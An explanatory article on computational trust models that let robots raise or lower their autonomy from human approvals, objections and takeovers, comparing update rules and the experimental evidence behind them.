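# Computational trust models that adjust a robot's autonomy from human feedback

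## What does it mean for a robot to adjust its autonomy to trust?

A robot's level of autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person's command or approval. One delivery robot waits for an order before every trip, while another plans its own rounds and reports at the end of the day. A designer can fix this level before the robot leaves the factory, or the robot can adjust it during use with a computational trust model. The model uses the reactions of the person working with the robot to estimate how far that person is willing to rely on it, and updates this trust estimate as new reactions come in. A second rule then sets the level of autonomy from the estimate.

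The result is a loop. The robot acts, and the person approves, objects, takes over, asks a question or does nothing. The trust estimate rises or falls in response, and if it has changed enough, the level of autonomy changes too. The person then reacts to the robot's next action. The estimate therefore partly shapes the evidence that will later confirm or correct it, which would not happen with a questionnaire whose answers don't affect the robot's behavior.

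*Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) presents a complete loop of this kind for a simulated game in which one person and two robots search buildings after an earthquake. The person can send a robot to a building or ask it "What are you doing?", and the software records when each message is sent. In practice rounds, each participant works with one robot of high autonomy and one of low autonomy, then rates their trust in each out of ten. From this the software learns how that participant's messages vary with trust (some people may send fewer status questions to a robot they trust more). Afterwards it infers trust from the messages alone. The level of autonomy is 1 − α, where α is the probability that a robot follows an instruction that contradicts its own reasoning. At a level of 0.9, a robot follows one such instruction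 in ten. Only the robots can detect gas leaks in this game, so a robot may well be right to refuse an order.

Many projects estimate trust but don't use the estimate to adjust the robot's behavior. A typical example, *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), fits models of trust to data from 51 people supervising a robotic system and leaves the use of the estimate to future work. In *Computational Trust in Robotics*, Semeraro, Romeo and colleagues (2024) observed that models of trust rarely change what a robot does during an interaction.

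### Trust, competence and the gaps between them

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on the robot when something is at stake. This shortens a definition that the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman gave in 1995, which Li and Zhang use. Letting a robot wander around an empty room doesn't require trust, because nothing is at stake.

In *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review, Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a machine and still not switch it on, because there is no time or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. The distinction is awkward for a robot because it can observe only what people say and do.

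Competence is the robot's actual probability of doing a given task acceptably. It varies by task, so one robot might have a competence of 0.95 at carrying laundry and 0.6 at stacking wine glasses. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato et al., 2020) uses a related definition, in which a system's true competence is the highest level of autonomy at which people do not need to override it. Like a trust model, this system learns from approvals and overrides, but it uses them as evidence about its own ability rather than about the person's state of mind.

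Calibration is how closely trust, or the autonomy based on it, matches the robot's competence. *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system for software that includes a language model, measures it as human trust minus an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, and counts trust as well calibrated if the gap is within a set tolerance in either direction. If trust is 0.8, competence is 0.6 and the tolerance is 0.1, the gap is +0.2 and the person overtrusts the robot. If trust fell to 0.65, the gap would be 0.05, which is within the tolerance. Riskier settings call for a smaller tolerance. The subtraction assumes, for convenience, that trust and competence share a scale, but a person who reports trust of 0.8 does not necessarily expect the robot to succeed eight times in ten.

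When people act on miscalibrated trust, they over-rely or under-rely on automation. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* over-relied on an automated navigation system and failed to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills under-relied on automated controllers, rejecting them and losing much of the benefit. More trust is therefore not always better. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends matching trust to capability by showing people who overtrust a robot when it may fail, and demonstrating its abilities to people who undertrust it.

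A robot that adjusts its autonomy to trust works from an estimate, which introduces another gap, the estimation error between estimated and actual trust. For example, if a robot's competence is 0.9, a person's trust is 0.5 and the trust estimate is 0.7, the person undertrusts the robot by 0.4 and the estimate is too high by 0.2. If the robot sets its autonomy from the estimate, it will do more than the person wants but less than it could do well. Because the estimation error brings autonomy closer to competence here, a test that counted only completed tasks might make the faulty estimate look like an improvement.

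Two other measures, responsiveness and acceptance, apply to the loop as a whole. Responsiveness is how quickly the trust estimate and the level of autonomy adjust to a real change, such as a worn gripper starting to drop things. Elsewhere in robotics, the word often has a broader sense. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses it for how a robot interprets a person's cues and offers support. Acceptance is whether people are willing to use the robot and prefer it to an alternative. Li and Zhang measured it partly by asking participants which of two versions they would choose to work with in future.

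### A household robot with four levels

For example, a household robot with four levels of autonomy is tidying up after breakfast, and someone has left a mug on the table.

| Level | What the robot does about the mug | How the person can respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Waits for commands | Nothing, until the person tells it to clear the mug | Give the command, or clear the mug by hand |
| 2. Proposes and waits for approval | Asks whether to clear it | Approve, reject or ignore the proposal |
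| 3. Acts unless vetoed | Announces that it will clear it, pauses, then does so | Veto the plan, stop the robot partway or let it carry on |
| 4. Acts and reports | Clears it and mentions this afterwards | Rate the action, complain or put the mug back |

If the person says nothing, the robot leaves the mug on the table at level 2 but takes it to the sink at level 3. An established ten-point scale of automation, which *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* applies to farm robots, makes the same distinction. At its level 4 the robot suggests an action and the person chooses, while at its level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the robot's action. According to Olatunji, Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults*, asking for agreement keeps people aware and in control but takes a lot of communication. They add that acting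 unless the person objects requires less communication but may leave people feeling that the robot is taking over.

Basich and colleagues use four levels close to these, which they call no autonomy, verified, supervised and unsupervised. At their lowest level the person does the job manually, whereas the household robot at level 1 still does the work on command. At their highest level no person is involved. The person can approve or disapprove actions only under verified autonomy, and can override the robot only under supervised autonomy. A robot that reached the highest level and stayed there would therefore receive no more of these signals, and a trust estimate based on them would stop changing even if the person's opinion changed. The household robot still reports to the person at level 4, which gives the person a chance to respond.

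A single autonomy level for every household task would be too crude. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), people considering robotic furniture often wanted it to ask before it closed a drawer or moved across the room, but they welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full or with routines such as taking medication. The household robot might reasonably use level 3 for laundry and level 2 for anything breakable.

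### What counts as feedback

Feedback is anything a person says or does that the robot uses to update its trust estimate. Explicit feedback is a judgement the person means to give, such as an approval, a rejection or a rating. In *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018), participants periodically report their trust as a number between 0 and 1, along with any change in it. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) averages a person's agreement with four statements about robots, each rated from 1 to 7. Answers of 6, 5, 4 and 5 average 5, which is about 0.67 when rescaled to between 0 and 1. Such numbers are easy to feed into a model, but asking for them interrupts people, and few would fill in a form for every small task.

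Implicit feedback is what people do for their own purposes while the robot observes them. It includes commands, status questions and interventions, in which a person stops the robot, corrects it or takes over. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) found that people are more likely to let a delivery robot work autonomously when their trust is high, so a switch to manual control suggests that trust is low. Implicit feedback requires no extra effort from the person, but it is ambiguous because someone might stop the robot out of distrust or because they want more coffee. Inaction is also ambiguous. In *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a language model plays a resident who notices that the robot has moved a laptop to the sofa. The simulated resident may correct the robot, go along with what it did or skip a planned step, and one reason for going along is to save effort.

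Some acts fall between the two kinds. A person may express the same objection by saying "no" at level 3, which is an explicit rejection, or by putting a hand on the robot's arm, which is an intervention.

People's reported trust can also differ from their behaviour. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues had 33 people meet Pepper, a humanoid robot. A person controlled the robot in every session, but the researchers told some participants that it was autonomous. Participants who believed this rated the robot as more sincere, with an average of 6.36 against 5.16. Yet 13 of those 16 showed the robot an identity document when it asked, compared with 12 of the 17 others, and none of the behaviours differed significantly between the groups. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. However,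 *Autonomy, Agency, and Trust*, a position paper by the same researchers, cites earlier work by Salem and colleagues in which a robot's performance strongly affected reported trust without always affecting behaviour. A model trained to predict ratings may therefore be a poor guide to what people will let a robot do, and a model trained to predict behaviour may be a poor guide to ratings.

### Whose trust the robot estimates

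"Robot trust" is ambiguous. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) use "natural trust" for a robot's estimate of another agent's trust in it, and "artificial trust" for a robot's own assessment of whether another agent is trustworthy. In their example of artificial trust, a robot helps someone set the table. If the person keeps dropping dishes, the robot may offer to carry them and suggest that the person fetch the cutlery.

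Artificial trust and natural trust call for different responses to the same event. Suppose the person takes a plate out of the household robot's gripper and drops it. A model of artificial trust would lower its rating of the person's plate-handling, giving the robot a reason to do more. A model of natural trust would record that the person did not want the robot to hold the plate, which is a reason for it to do less. The loop described above uses natural trust.

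### The field from 2013 to 2023

The same review by Vinanzi and colleagues gives the best available count of the trust models researchers have built. They searched three databases for work published from 2013 to 2023 and found 1,916 papers. Removing duplicates, reviews and early-access papers left 1,429. Screening titles and abstracts left 438, and closer inspection left 101. To be included, a paper had to contain a quantitative model of trust and an experiment that tested it. The reviewers excluded models based solely on a regression on trust measurements from an earlier user study, because those models had not helped a robot make decisions. Annual output rose from 3 papers in 2013 to 19 in 2023.

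| Type of model | How it represents trust | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A formula that always gives the same value for the same inputs | 54 |
| Probabilistic | Probabilities that change as evidence arrives | 28 |
| Machine learning | A relationship learned from data or by trial and error | 8 |
| Game theory | Payoffs that depend on the choices of both parties | 2 |
| Mixed | More than one of these methods | 9 |

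These figures cover more than robots that estimate human trust. About half the papers deal with natural trust alone, and ten model trust in both directions.

The tests often took place in conditions unlike daily life. Fifty-five papers relied on simulation alone, and some of those simulations were purely numerical: researchers chose the robot's characteristics and computed the resulting trust. Thirty papers used physical robots, mostly in laboratories. Eight used what the reviewers call online studies, in which people watch videos or operate a simulation, sometimes in person. The remaining eight combined settings. Only two of the 101 papers compared their model with other researchers' models, so a method's popularity is weak evidence of how well it works.

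Simple formulas are the most common way to compute trust. Counting mixed models, 57 papers use a deterministic method, and 35 of those compute trust as a weighted sum of factors such as success rate and speed. Vinanzi and colleagues say this is because such models are easy to build and interpret, and they suspect some conservatism as well.

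## How do increment and penalty rules update trust?

In the simplest deterministic model of trust, the robot raises its trust estimate by a fixed increment, a, after each approval and lowers it by a fixed penalty, b, after each rejection. The estimate cannot go above 1 or below 0.

Suppose the household robot's trust estimate starts at 0.50, with an increment of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.20. The person approves three actions, which raises the estimate to 0.65. Then the robot takes away a mug that is still half full, the person objects, and the estimate drops to 0.45. The robot needs four more approvals to get back to 0.65.

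A rule like this takes very little computation, and a designer can explain it to the person in a sentence, but its effect over hundreds of actions is harder to see.

### Fixed steps

Let p be the approval rate, the share of the robot's actions that the person approves. (It equals the robot's competence only if the person judges every action, and judges it correctly.) Each action raises the estimate by a with probability p and lowers it by b with probability 1 − p. Away from the limits, the average change per action, or drift, is therefore

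pa − (1 − p)b

The drift is zero when pa = (1 − p)b, which gives a break-even approval rate of b/(a + b). With an increment of a = 0.05 and a penalty of b = 0.20, the break-even rate is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, so the estimate tends to rise only if the person approves more than 80% of actions.

| Approval rate | Average change per action | Long-run average of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.025 | About 0.19 |
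| 0.80 | 0 | Wanders over the whole range |
| 0.90 | +0.025 | About 0.90 |
| 0.95 | +0.0375 | About 0.97 |

The last column assumes that every action has the same chance of approval, whatever came before.

The drift does not depend on the current trust estimate. It is the same at 0.3 as at 0.9, so nothing brings the estimate back once it has gone too far in one direction. The estimate keeps moving that way until it reaches a limit, then stays near the limit and only occasionally moves away.

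At an approval rate of 0.9, the long-run average of 0.90 matches the approval rate only by a coincidence of the step sizes. The estimate spends more than half its time at exactly 1 and the rest recovering from rejections. Smaller steps push the estimate closer to the extremes instead of making it more precise. If the designer halves both steps, the break-even rate stays at 0.8, but the long-run average rises to about 0.95. At an approval rate of 0.7, the same change lowers the average from 0.19 to about 0.10.

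The fixed-step rule is really a test of whether the approval rate is above b/(a + b). That may be all a designer needs for a yes-or-no decision, but the estimate is a poor guide to how often the person approves. The upper limit also throws information away. Ten approvals in a row take the household robot from 0.50 to 1, and the next thousand leave no trace, so one objection then costs a robot with ten approvals and a robot with a thousand the same 0.20. (Models that keep a count of past events, which the next section covers, do not have this problem.)

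### Proportional steps

A small change gives the estimate somewhere to settle. After an approval, the robot moves the estimate a fraction u of the way from its current value to 1. After a rejection, it moves the estimate a fraction d of the way to 0. If T is the current estimate:

- after an approval, the new estimate is T + u(1 − T)
- after a rejection, the new estimate is T − dT

The limits now take care of themselves, because a fraction of the remaining distance never overshoots. The average change per action is

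pu(1 − T) − (1 − p)dT

This does depend on T. A high estimate has little room to rise and a lot to lose, and a low one has the opposite. The two effects balance at the resting point:

T* = pu / (pu + (1 − p)d)

With u = 0.1, d = 0.3 and p = 0.9, the resting point is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.03) = 0.75. An estimate of 0.5 rises by 0.03 on average after the next action, and an estimate of 0.9 falls by 0.018 on average.

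The odds of the resting point, T*/(1 − T*), equal the odds of approval multiplied by u/d. If u and d are equal, the estimate rests at the approval rate. If the penalty fraction d is three times the increment fraction u, an approval rate of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) gives odds of 3 to 1, so the estimate rests at 0.75.

| Approval rate | Resting point if u = d | Resting point if d = 3u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
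| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The resting point is an average, and the trust estimate keeps moving around it. With u = 0.1 and d = 0.3, an estimate of 0.75 rises to 0.775 after one approval or falls to 0.525 after one rejection. Smaller values of u and d would make the estimate steadier but slower to recover, a trade-off covered in the later comparison of how models react to errors.

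Fixed and proportional steps are both special cases of a linear model in which new trust equals α times old trust plus β, with a different α and β for each kind of event. Fixed steps set α to 1. Proportional steps set it to 1 − u after an approval and 1 − d after a rejection. To find values that match how people behave, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, fitted the model to responses from 222 people who watched videos of a robot arm clearing three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm went for an object, the participant either let it continue or intervened, and then answered four questions about trust on a seven-point scale. When trust was already high, failures lowered it more and successes raised it less, which matches the proportional rule.

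In the same data, when participants intervened by taking an object themselves, their trust stayed the same or fell slightly, much less than after they watched a failure. This makes sense, as they never found out whether the robot would have dropped the object. An intervention is often a sign that trust was already low, and a rule that applies a full penalty for each one treats that low trust as a new loss. Chen and colleagues also found that the same outcome changed trust more early in the task than late. A rule with constant settings cannot represent an effect of timing itself, although proportional increments do shrink as trust grows.

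### When a heavy penalty is worth its cost

A designer might make the penalty larger than the increment for either of two reasons. People may lose trust faster than they gain it, so a larger penalty would make the trust estimate more accurate. Or errors may do more damage than requests for approval, so the designer wants the robot to be slow to act alone, even if that makes the estimate too low. These reasons are easy to confuse, but they can justify quite different values for the penalty and increment.

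Let c be the burden of a request for approval, in time and irritation, and H the harm of an unwanted action, and suppose that asking always prevents the unwanted action. If the person would approve a fraction p of the robot's actions, acting without asking is better on average when (1 − p)H < c, or p > 1 − c/H. If an error is five times as bad as a question, the robot should act alone once the person would approve more than 80% of its actions. This is the break-even rate of the fixed-step rule with a penalty four times the increment. In general, the matching ratio of penalty to increment, b/a, is H/c − 1. If breaking a wine glass is as bad as asking fifty questions, the penalty would have to be 49 times the increment.

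With the proportional rule, the right penalty also depends on the trust estimate at which the robot starts to act alone. Suppose this threshold is 0.8. With d = 3u, the resting point reaches 0.8 only when the approval rate passes about 92%. If one error is as bad as five questions, the robot should act alone from 80% upwards, so between 80% and 92% it asks more than it should. If one error is as bad as fifty questions, the robot should act alone only above 98%, so even this penalty is too light, and between 92% and 98% the robot acts alone when it should ask. A high threshold and a heavy penalty both make the robot more careful, so a designer who sets them separately may get more caution than intended.

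When some errors matter much more than others, designers usually multiply the penalty by a weight. The household robot could use a weight of 0.25 for putting a mug in the wrong cupboard and 1 for breaking a glass, which would lower the trust estimate by 0.05 and 0.20 respectively. Chen and colleagues ranked harms similarly when they scored their robot and participants as a team. The team lost no points if the robot failed with a sealed bottle, 4 if it dropped the fish and 9 if it broke the wine glass. These points measured the team's performance and did not feed directly into the trust estimate, but a designer could derive penalty weights from them.

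Even with weights, additive rules can let small successes offset serious accidents. At an increment of 0.05, four correctly cleared mugs offset the broken glass, although clearing mugs is little evidence of how the robot handles glasses. A separate trust estimate for fragile objects would address this better than a larger weight.

People's reactions don't follow harm very closely either. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. Counting the rating as negative for bets on the coin gives a score from −5 to 5. The score fell by an average of 3.40 after the robot pushed the bottle around without gripping it, and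 by 2.46 after it froze for 15 seconds. It fell by only 0.67 after the robot threw away a stapler instead, and rose by 0.19 after it threw away a reusable thermos. Losing a thermos is surely worse than nudging a bottle, but 42% of the people who saw the thermos thrown away thought the robot had succeeded.

Violette and colleagues call their evidence for differences between the failures weak because it narrowly missed their threshold after they corrected for multiple tests. The bets also covered only one task, and a robot that can put a stapler in a bin can probably do the same with a bottle. Still, the result suggests that harm weights are justified as protection. They may make the robot safer while making its estimate of the person's trust less accurate.

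### Do failures count for more than successes?

The main evidence that a heavy penalty makes a trust model more accurate is negativity bias, the tendency of a failure to lower trust by more than a success raises it. Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with a simulated pasteurization plant was an early demonstration. Trust grew mildly while the pumps worked, then dropped sharply at two faults. With only two faults, it was hard to tell whether people were reacting to failure or to surprise.

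*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports a test with many more errors. Each of 75 participants completed 40 trials. In each trial, they picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received a suggestion from a software aid, gave a final answer and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Because participants answered both before and after the suggestion, the researchers could compare trials that differed only in whether the aid was right.

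*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust after a robot delivered material and showed a happy face, and again after a scripted failure. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) fitted separate weights for success and failure within a probabilistic model, for a task in which a robot brought tiles to a target.

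| Study and comparison | Success | Failure | Failure ÷ success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, person wrong before and after the advice | +1.6 | −4.2 | 2.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, person right before and after the advice | +1.2 | −3.7 | 3.1 |
| *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, material delivery | +11.2 | −19.5 | 1.7 |
| Violette and colleagues, failed grip | +1.31 | −3.40 | 2.6 |
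| Violette and colleagues, stapler in the trash | +1.31 | −0.67 | 0.5 |
| *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, fitted weights | 3.79 | 4.54 | 1.2 |

In every row except the stapler, failures change trust more than successes do, but the ratio varies from 1.2 to 3.1. Part of this spread comes from the kind of error. Yang and colleagues found that bad advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if it led a person to abandon a correct answer, and by 3.7 if the person ignored it and stayed right. Good advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the person had been wrong at first, and by 1.2 when the person had been right all along.

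Another part of the spread may come from the limits of the trust scale. At a trust of 70 out of 100, trust can rise by 30 points or fall by 70. Someone who always moved the same fraction of the available distance would lose 7 points for every 3 gained, a ratio of 2.3 without any bias. In the picture experiment, trust after the last trial averaged 57, 74 and 82 for the three levels of reliability, or about 70 overall. If trust also averaged about 70 across all trials, a rise of 1.6 covers 5.3% of the distance to 100 and a fall of 4.2 covers 6% of the distance to 0. Measured this way, the fall-to-rise ratio shrinks from 2.6 to about 1.1, and the ratio for the other pair shrinks from 3.1 to about 1.3.

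The delivery result even reverses when each change is measured against the room left on the scale. Trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the success, then fell to 57.0 after the failure. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, the success covered 32% of the distance to the top and the failure only 25% of the distance to the bottom. This is weak evidence because the success always came before the failure and included a happy face, but it shows that the answer depends heavily on how the change is measured.

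These are rough calculations from averages, and individual ratings could give better estimates. They suggest that a designer should not copy a ratio from one rule to another. A penalty about three times the increment may describe people well in a fixed-step rule, at least while trust is around 70, but making d three times u in a proportional rule would give trust estimates that are far too low. The fitted ratio of 1.2 is consistent with the converted figures, and it comes from a model that, like the proportional rule, moves its estimate part of the way towards 1 or 0.

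In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), 65 students commanded a simulated robot arm on a space station and moved a trust slider whenever they liked. Ratings changed by an average of +16.3 points for a control program that never made mistakes and −14.7 for one that misplaced half of its objects. These averages are similar in size, but the second mixes correct and incorrect placements, so the effect of a single failure could be much larger. The experiment therefore can't settle whether failures change trust more than successes do. For designers, the more useful finding is that participants adjusted the slider after only 556 of 2,061 placements, mostly at the end of a set of four. A rule that updates trust after every action assumes that people revise their judgements more regularly than these participants did.

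### Where the ratio of 1.5 comes from

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) models negativity bias by making each negative event count 1.5 times as much as a positive one. Kalluri credits this figure to a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, and describes it as an established finding.

The abstract of *Evolving Trust in Robots* mentions no ratio of losses to gains. It describes a search for factors that go with trust, grouped into those of the person, the robot and the context. Kalluri's table of the meta-analysis lists correlations, from 0.60 for robot performance down to 0.17 for features of the task. A correlation of 0.60 means that people tend to trust better-performing robots more. It doesn't show whether trust falls faster than it rises, so the 1.5 ratio can't be calculated from it. Unless someone points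 to the underlying measurement, the ratio is best treated as an assumption of the simulation, though not an unreasonable one, since it falls within the range in the table above.

The simulation also uses 1.5 as a benchmark for the total trust lost over a run divided by the total trust gained. Unlike the ratio of a single penalty to a single increment, this ratio depends on how often failures happen. If each failure counts 1.5 times as much as a success and one action in ten fails, total losses are 1.5 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.17 times total gains. We should therefore expect a reliable robot's cumulative ratio to be well below 1.5.

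Kalluri found an average cumulative ratio of trust losses to gains of 0.31 and attributes it partly to the scarcity of failures. Scarcity can't fully explain it, because only 51% of tasks succeeded in the baseline scenario. Losses there should have been around 1.5 times gains, yet the ratio was 0.225. Most of the gains must have come from something other than successful tasks, and Kalluri's other explanation is that communication and transparency also restore trust in the model. In a scenario with unreliable robots, average trust rose from 70 to 73 even though two thirds of tasks failed. A robot that set its autonomy from such an estimate would keep that autonomy while failing most of its tasks, even if the nominal penalty for each failure was heavy.

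### From a running total to a change of behaviour

The rules described so far produce a trust estimate but don't specify what the robot does with it. *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric* (Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, 2014) describes a system that uses feedback to calculate an "inverse trust estimate" and then changes the robot's behaviour based on it. An earlier measure by Kaniarasu and colleagues counted warnings and takeovers. It closely matched people's survey answers, but nothing in it could raise the estimate. Floyd and colleagues changed this by letting completed work raise the estimate.

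Their robot was a simulated ground vehicle that drove between two points in a town on command. It adapts as follows.

1. The robot picks a behaviour, meaning a combination of settings, and starts a running total at zero.
2. Each command that it completes adds 1 to the total. Each command that it fails, or that the operator interrupts, subtracts 1. A weight between 0 and 1 can shrink any of these steps, so that an interruption for slowness counts for less than one for injuring somebody.
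3. If the total reaches +5, the robot concludes that the operator trusts this behaviour, and keeps it.
4. If the total reaches −5, the robot records the behaviour as untrustworthy, along with how long it lasted, and switches to another.
5. Between these thresholds, the robot carries on and collects more feedback.

This is the fixed-step rule with equal steps and without the limits at 0 and 1. Its break-even approval rate is 50%, so the total is a lenient test. If every weight is 1 and each command has the same chance p of going well, the probability of reaching +5 before −5 is 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)⁵). For a behaviour that goes well 60% of the time, this probability is 88%, so the robot would usually label it trustworthy even though it fails or annoys the operator four times in ten. A penalty heavier than the increment would make the test stricter, but the robot would also reject some good behaviours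 after an unlucky start.

From a total of −5, the robot can infer that something is wrong, but not what. In the basic version of the system, it goes back to the rejected behaviour that lasted longest, assuming it was the least bad, and tries one of the untested combinations closest to it, chosen at random.

The version with memory uses case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding a similar old one. Each stored case contains the behaviours that an operator rejected, how quickly each one failed, and the behaviour that finally worked. When a new operator starts rejecting behaviours, the robot finds the case with the most similar history and tries that case's solution first. If two operators lose patience with slow driving after about the same time, the same behaviour will probably satisfy both. The robot uses the random search only if no stored case helps, and then saves the result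 as a new case.

Floyd and colleagues tested both versions on three simulated operators. The first cared about speed and interrupted with 95% probability if a trip took over 15 seconds, but only 5% if the vehicle hit something. The second had these probabilities reversed, and the third used 95% for both. The robot could choose among 20 speeds, from 0.5 to 10 metres per second, and 20 safety distances from obstacles, from 0.1 to 2 metres, giving 400 combinations. Each operator went through 500 trials, and a trial ended when the robot found a behaviour it considered trustworthy.

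| Simulated operator | Behaviours tried, random search | Behaviours tried, with past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on speed | 20.3 | 1.6 |
| Focused on safety | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Wants both | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| Chosen at random each time | 14.6 | 1.6 |

Both versions ended up with similar settings, but the version with memory reached them sooner. This speed matters because each rejected behaviour takes at least five failures or interruptions to reach −5. If the counts of behaviours tried include the one that finally worked, the speed-focused operator went through about 3 failures or interruptions on average with memory and at least 97 with the random search, which is far more than a real person would tolerate before switching the robot off.

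The averages understate how many behaviours the robot tries with its early users. With the speed-focused operator, the robot stored 24 cases, which means that 24 of the 500 trials needed some random search. In those trials, the number of behaviours tried was close to the average for random search alone. Floyd and colleagues suggest that the designer supply some cases in advance, which would spare early users some of this searching.

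A companion paper from the same year, *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, shows what the search found without past cases. The robot never settled on a speed below 3.5 metres per second for the speed-focused operator, or on a safety distance below 0.4 metres for the safety-focused one. Through trial and error, it also found bad settings that a designer might have missed, even though the feedback contained no reasons. For example, a safety distance of 0.9 metres led the vehicle through a narrow gap, where it had to slow down and ran out of time, while 0.8 and 1.0 metres both worked.

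These results all came from simulated operators whose preferences never changed and who interrupted only because they were dissatisfied. The robot's design relies on the same assumptions, so the simulation could not test what happens when they fail, for example when a person interrupts because plans have changed. Floyd and colleagues also left overtrust to future work. Their robot searches for behaviour that people will tolerate, so nothing prompts it to improve when a person tolerates poor work.

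Speed and safety distance are not quite levels of autonomy, either, because the vehicle needs just as many commands at 10 metres per second as at 2. A designer could add the level of autonomy to the method as another setting, but the search does not distinguish between raising and lowering it. After a run of interruptions, the search might try a neighbouring combination in which the robot asks for approval less often, although a person who has just stopped the robot five times would presumably want it to ask more often.

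## How do models of trust take past experience into account?

Neither the fixed-step rule nor the proportional rule records how much experience a trust estimate is based on. An objection when the estimate is 0.75 has the same effect whether that estimate comes from four actions or four thousand. People may well react differently. Someone who has watched a robot clear the table every morning for a year will probably overlook a dropped spoon that would worry a new owner.

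Trust models take past experience into account in two main ways. Linear time-series models carry over a share of earlier trust and add the effects of recent events. Beta models, named after the beta probability distribution, count good and bad experiences, so they also record how much experience a person has had with the robot.

### Carrying trust forward

The usual starting point is an equation from Lee and Moray's 1992 pasteurization experiment. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. A pump failed in one trial on one day and in every trial on another. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, set out the equation, which amounts to:

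trust = φ₁ × previous trust + A₁ × (performance + φ₂ × previous performance) + A₂ × (fault + φ₃ × previous fault) + random variation

φ₁ is the share of trust carried over from one trial to the next. A₁ and A₂ are the immediate effects of performance and faults, while φ₂ and φ₃ allow the previous trial to affect trust beyond this carry-over.

Suppose that φ₁ is 0.6, φ₃ is 0.2 and a fault initially lowers trust by 2 points. The loss is 2 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.6 points one trial later, then 0.96 and 0.58 points in the next two trials. If φ₃ were zero, the loss would shrink faster, from 2 to 1.2, 0.72 and 0.43. This lingering effect matches the evidence from the plant in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), where the effects of faults on trust spread over several trials.

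Lee also found that a time-series model could describe when operators used the plant's three automatic controllers, but the model needed to include operators' confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases as well as their trust. Together, these three factors accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use. A robot that treats every takeover as a loss of trust could therefore misread a person who takes over because they are confident in their own skill.

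Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, fitted a simpler linear model that covered more kinds of event. Eleven people supervised a simulated robot arm on wheels as it collected items from grocery shelves. At the same time, they had to keep a mouse cursor inside a moving ball. In each of 60 trials, the robot either tried to collect an item or asked the person to do it by remote control, and the person could interrupt any attempt. Participants then rated their trust on an 11-point scale.

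In the fitted model, 92% of trust carries over to the next trial, and the latest event adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The table applies this to a person whose trust is 7. The last column shows the level where trust would settle if the same event happened on every trial. This level is the event's effect divided by 0.08.

| Event | Fitted effect | Trust after the event | Settling point |
|---|---|---|---|
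| Robot succeeds, path clear | +0.76 | 7.20 | 9.5 |
| Robot succeeds, obstacle in the way | +0.78 | 7.22 | 9.8 |
| Robot asks for help, path clear | +0.26 | 6.70 | 3.3 |
| Robot asks for help, obstacle in the way | +0.52 | 6.96 | 6.5 |
| Robot fails, path clear | −0.38 | 6.06 | Below 0 |
| Robot fails, obstacle in the way | −0.43 | 6.01 | Below 0 |
| Person interrupts | −0.12 | 6.32 | Below 0 |

The fitted effects are easy to misread because trust loses 8% in every trial before the event's effect is added. At a trust of 7, a failure lowers trust by almost a full point and a success raises it by about 0.2, although the fitted effects make successes appear to matter more. Mangalindan and Srivastava take the positive values for requests as a sign that asking for help can repair and increase trust, but in their equation this is true only when trust is fairly low. Asking for help with a blocked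 item raises trust from 5 to 5.12, but it slightly lowers a trust of 7. Another weakness of linear models is that nothing in the equation keeps trust on the scale, so some settling points are below zero.

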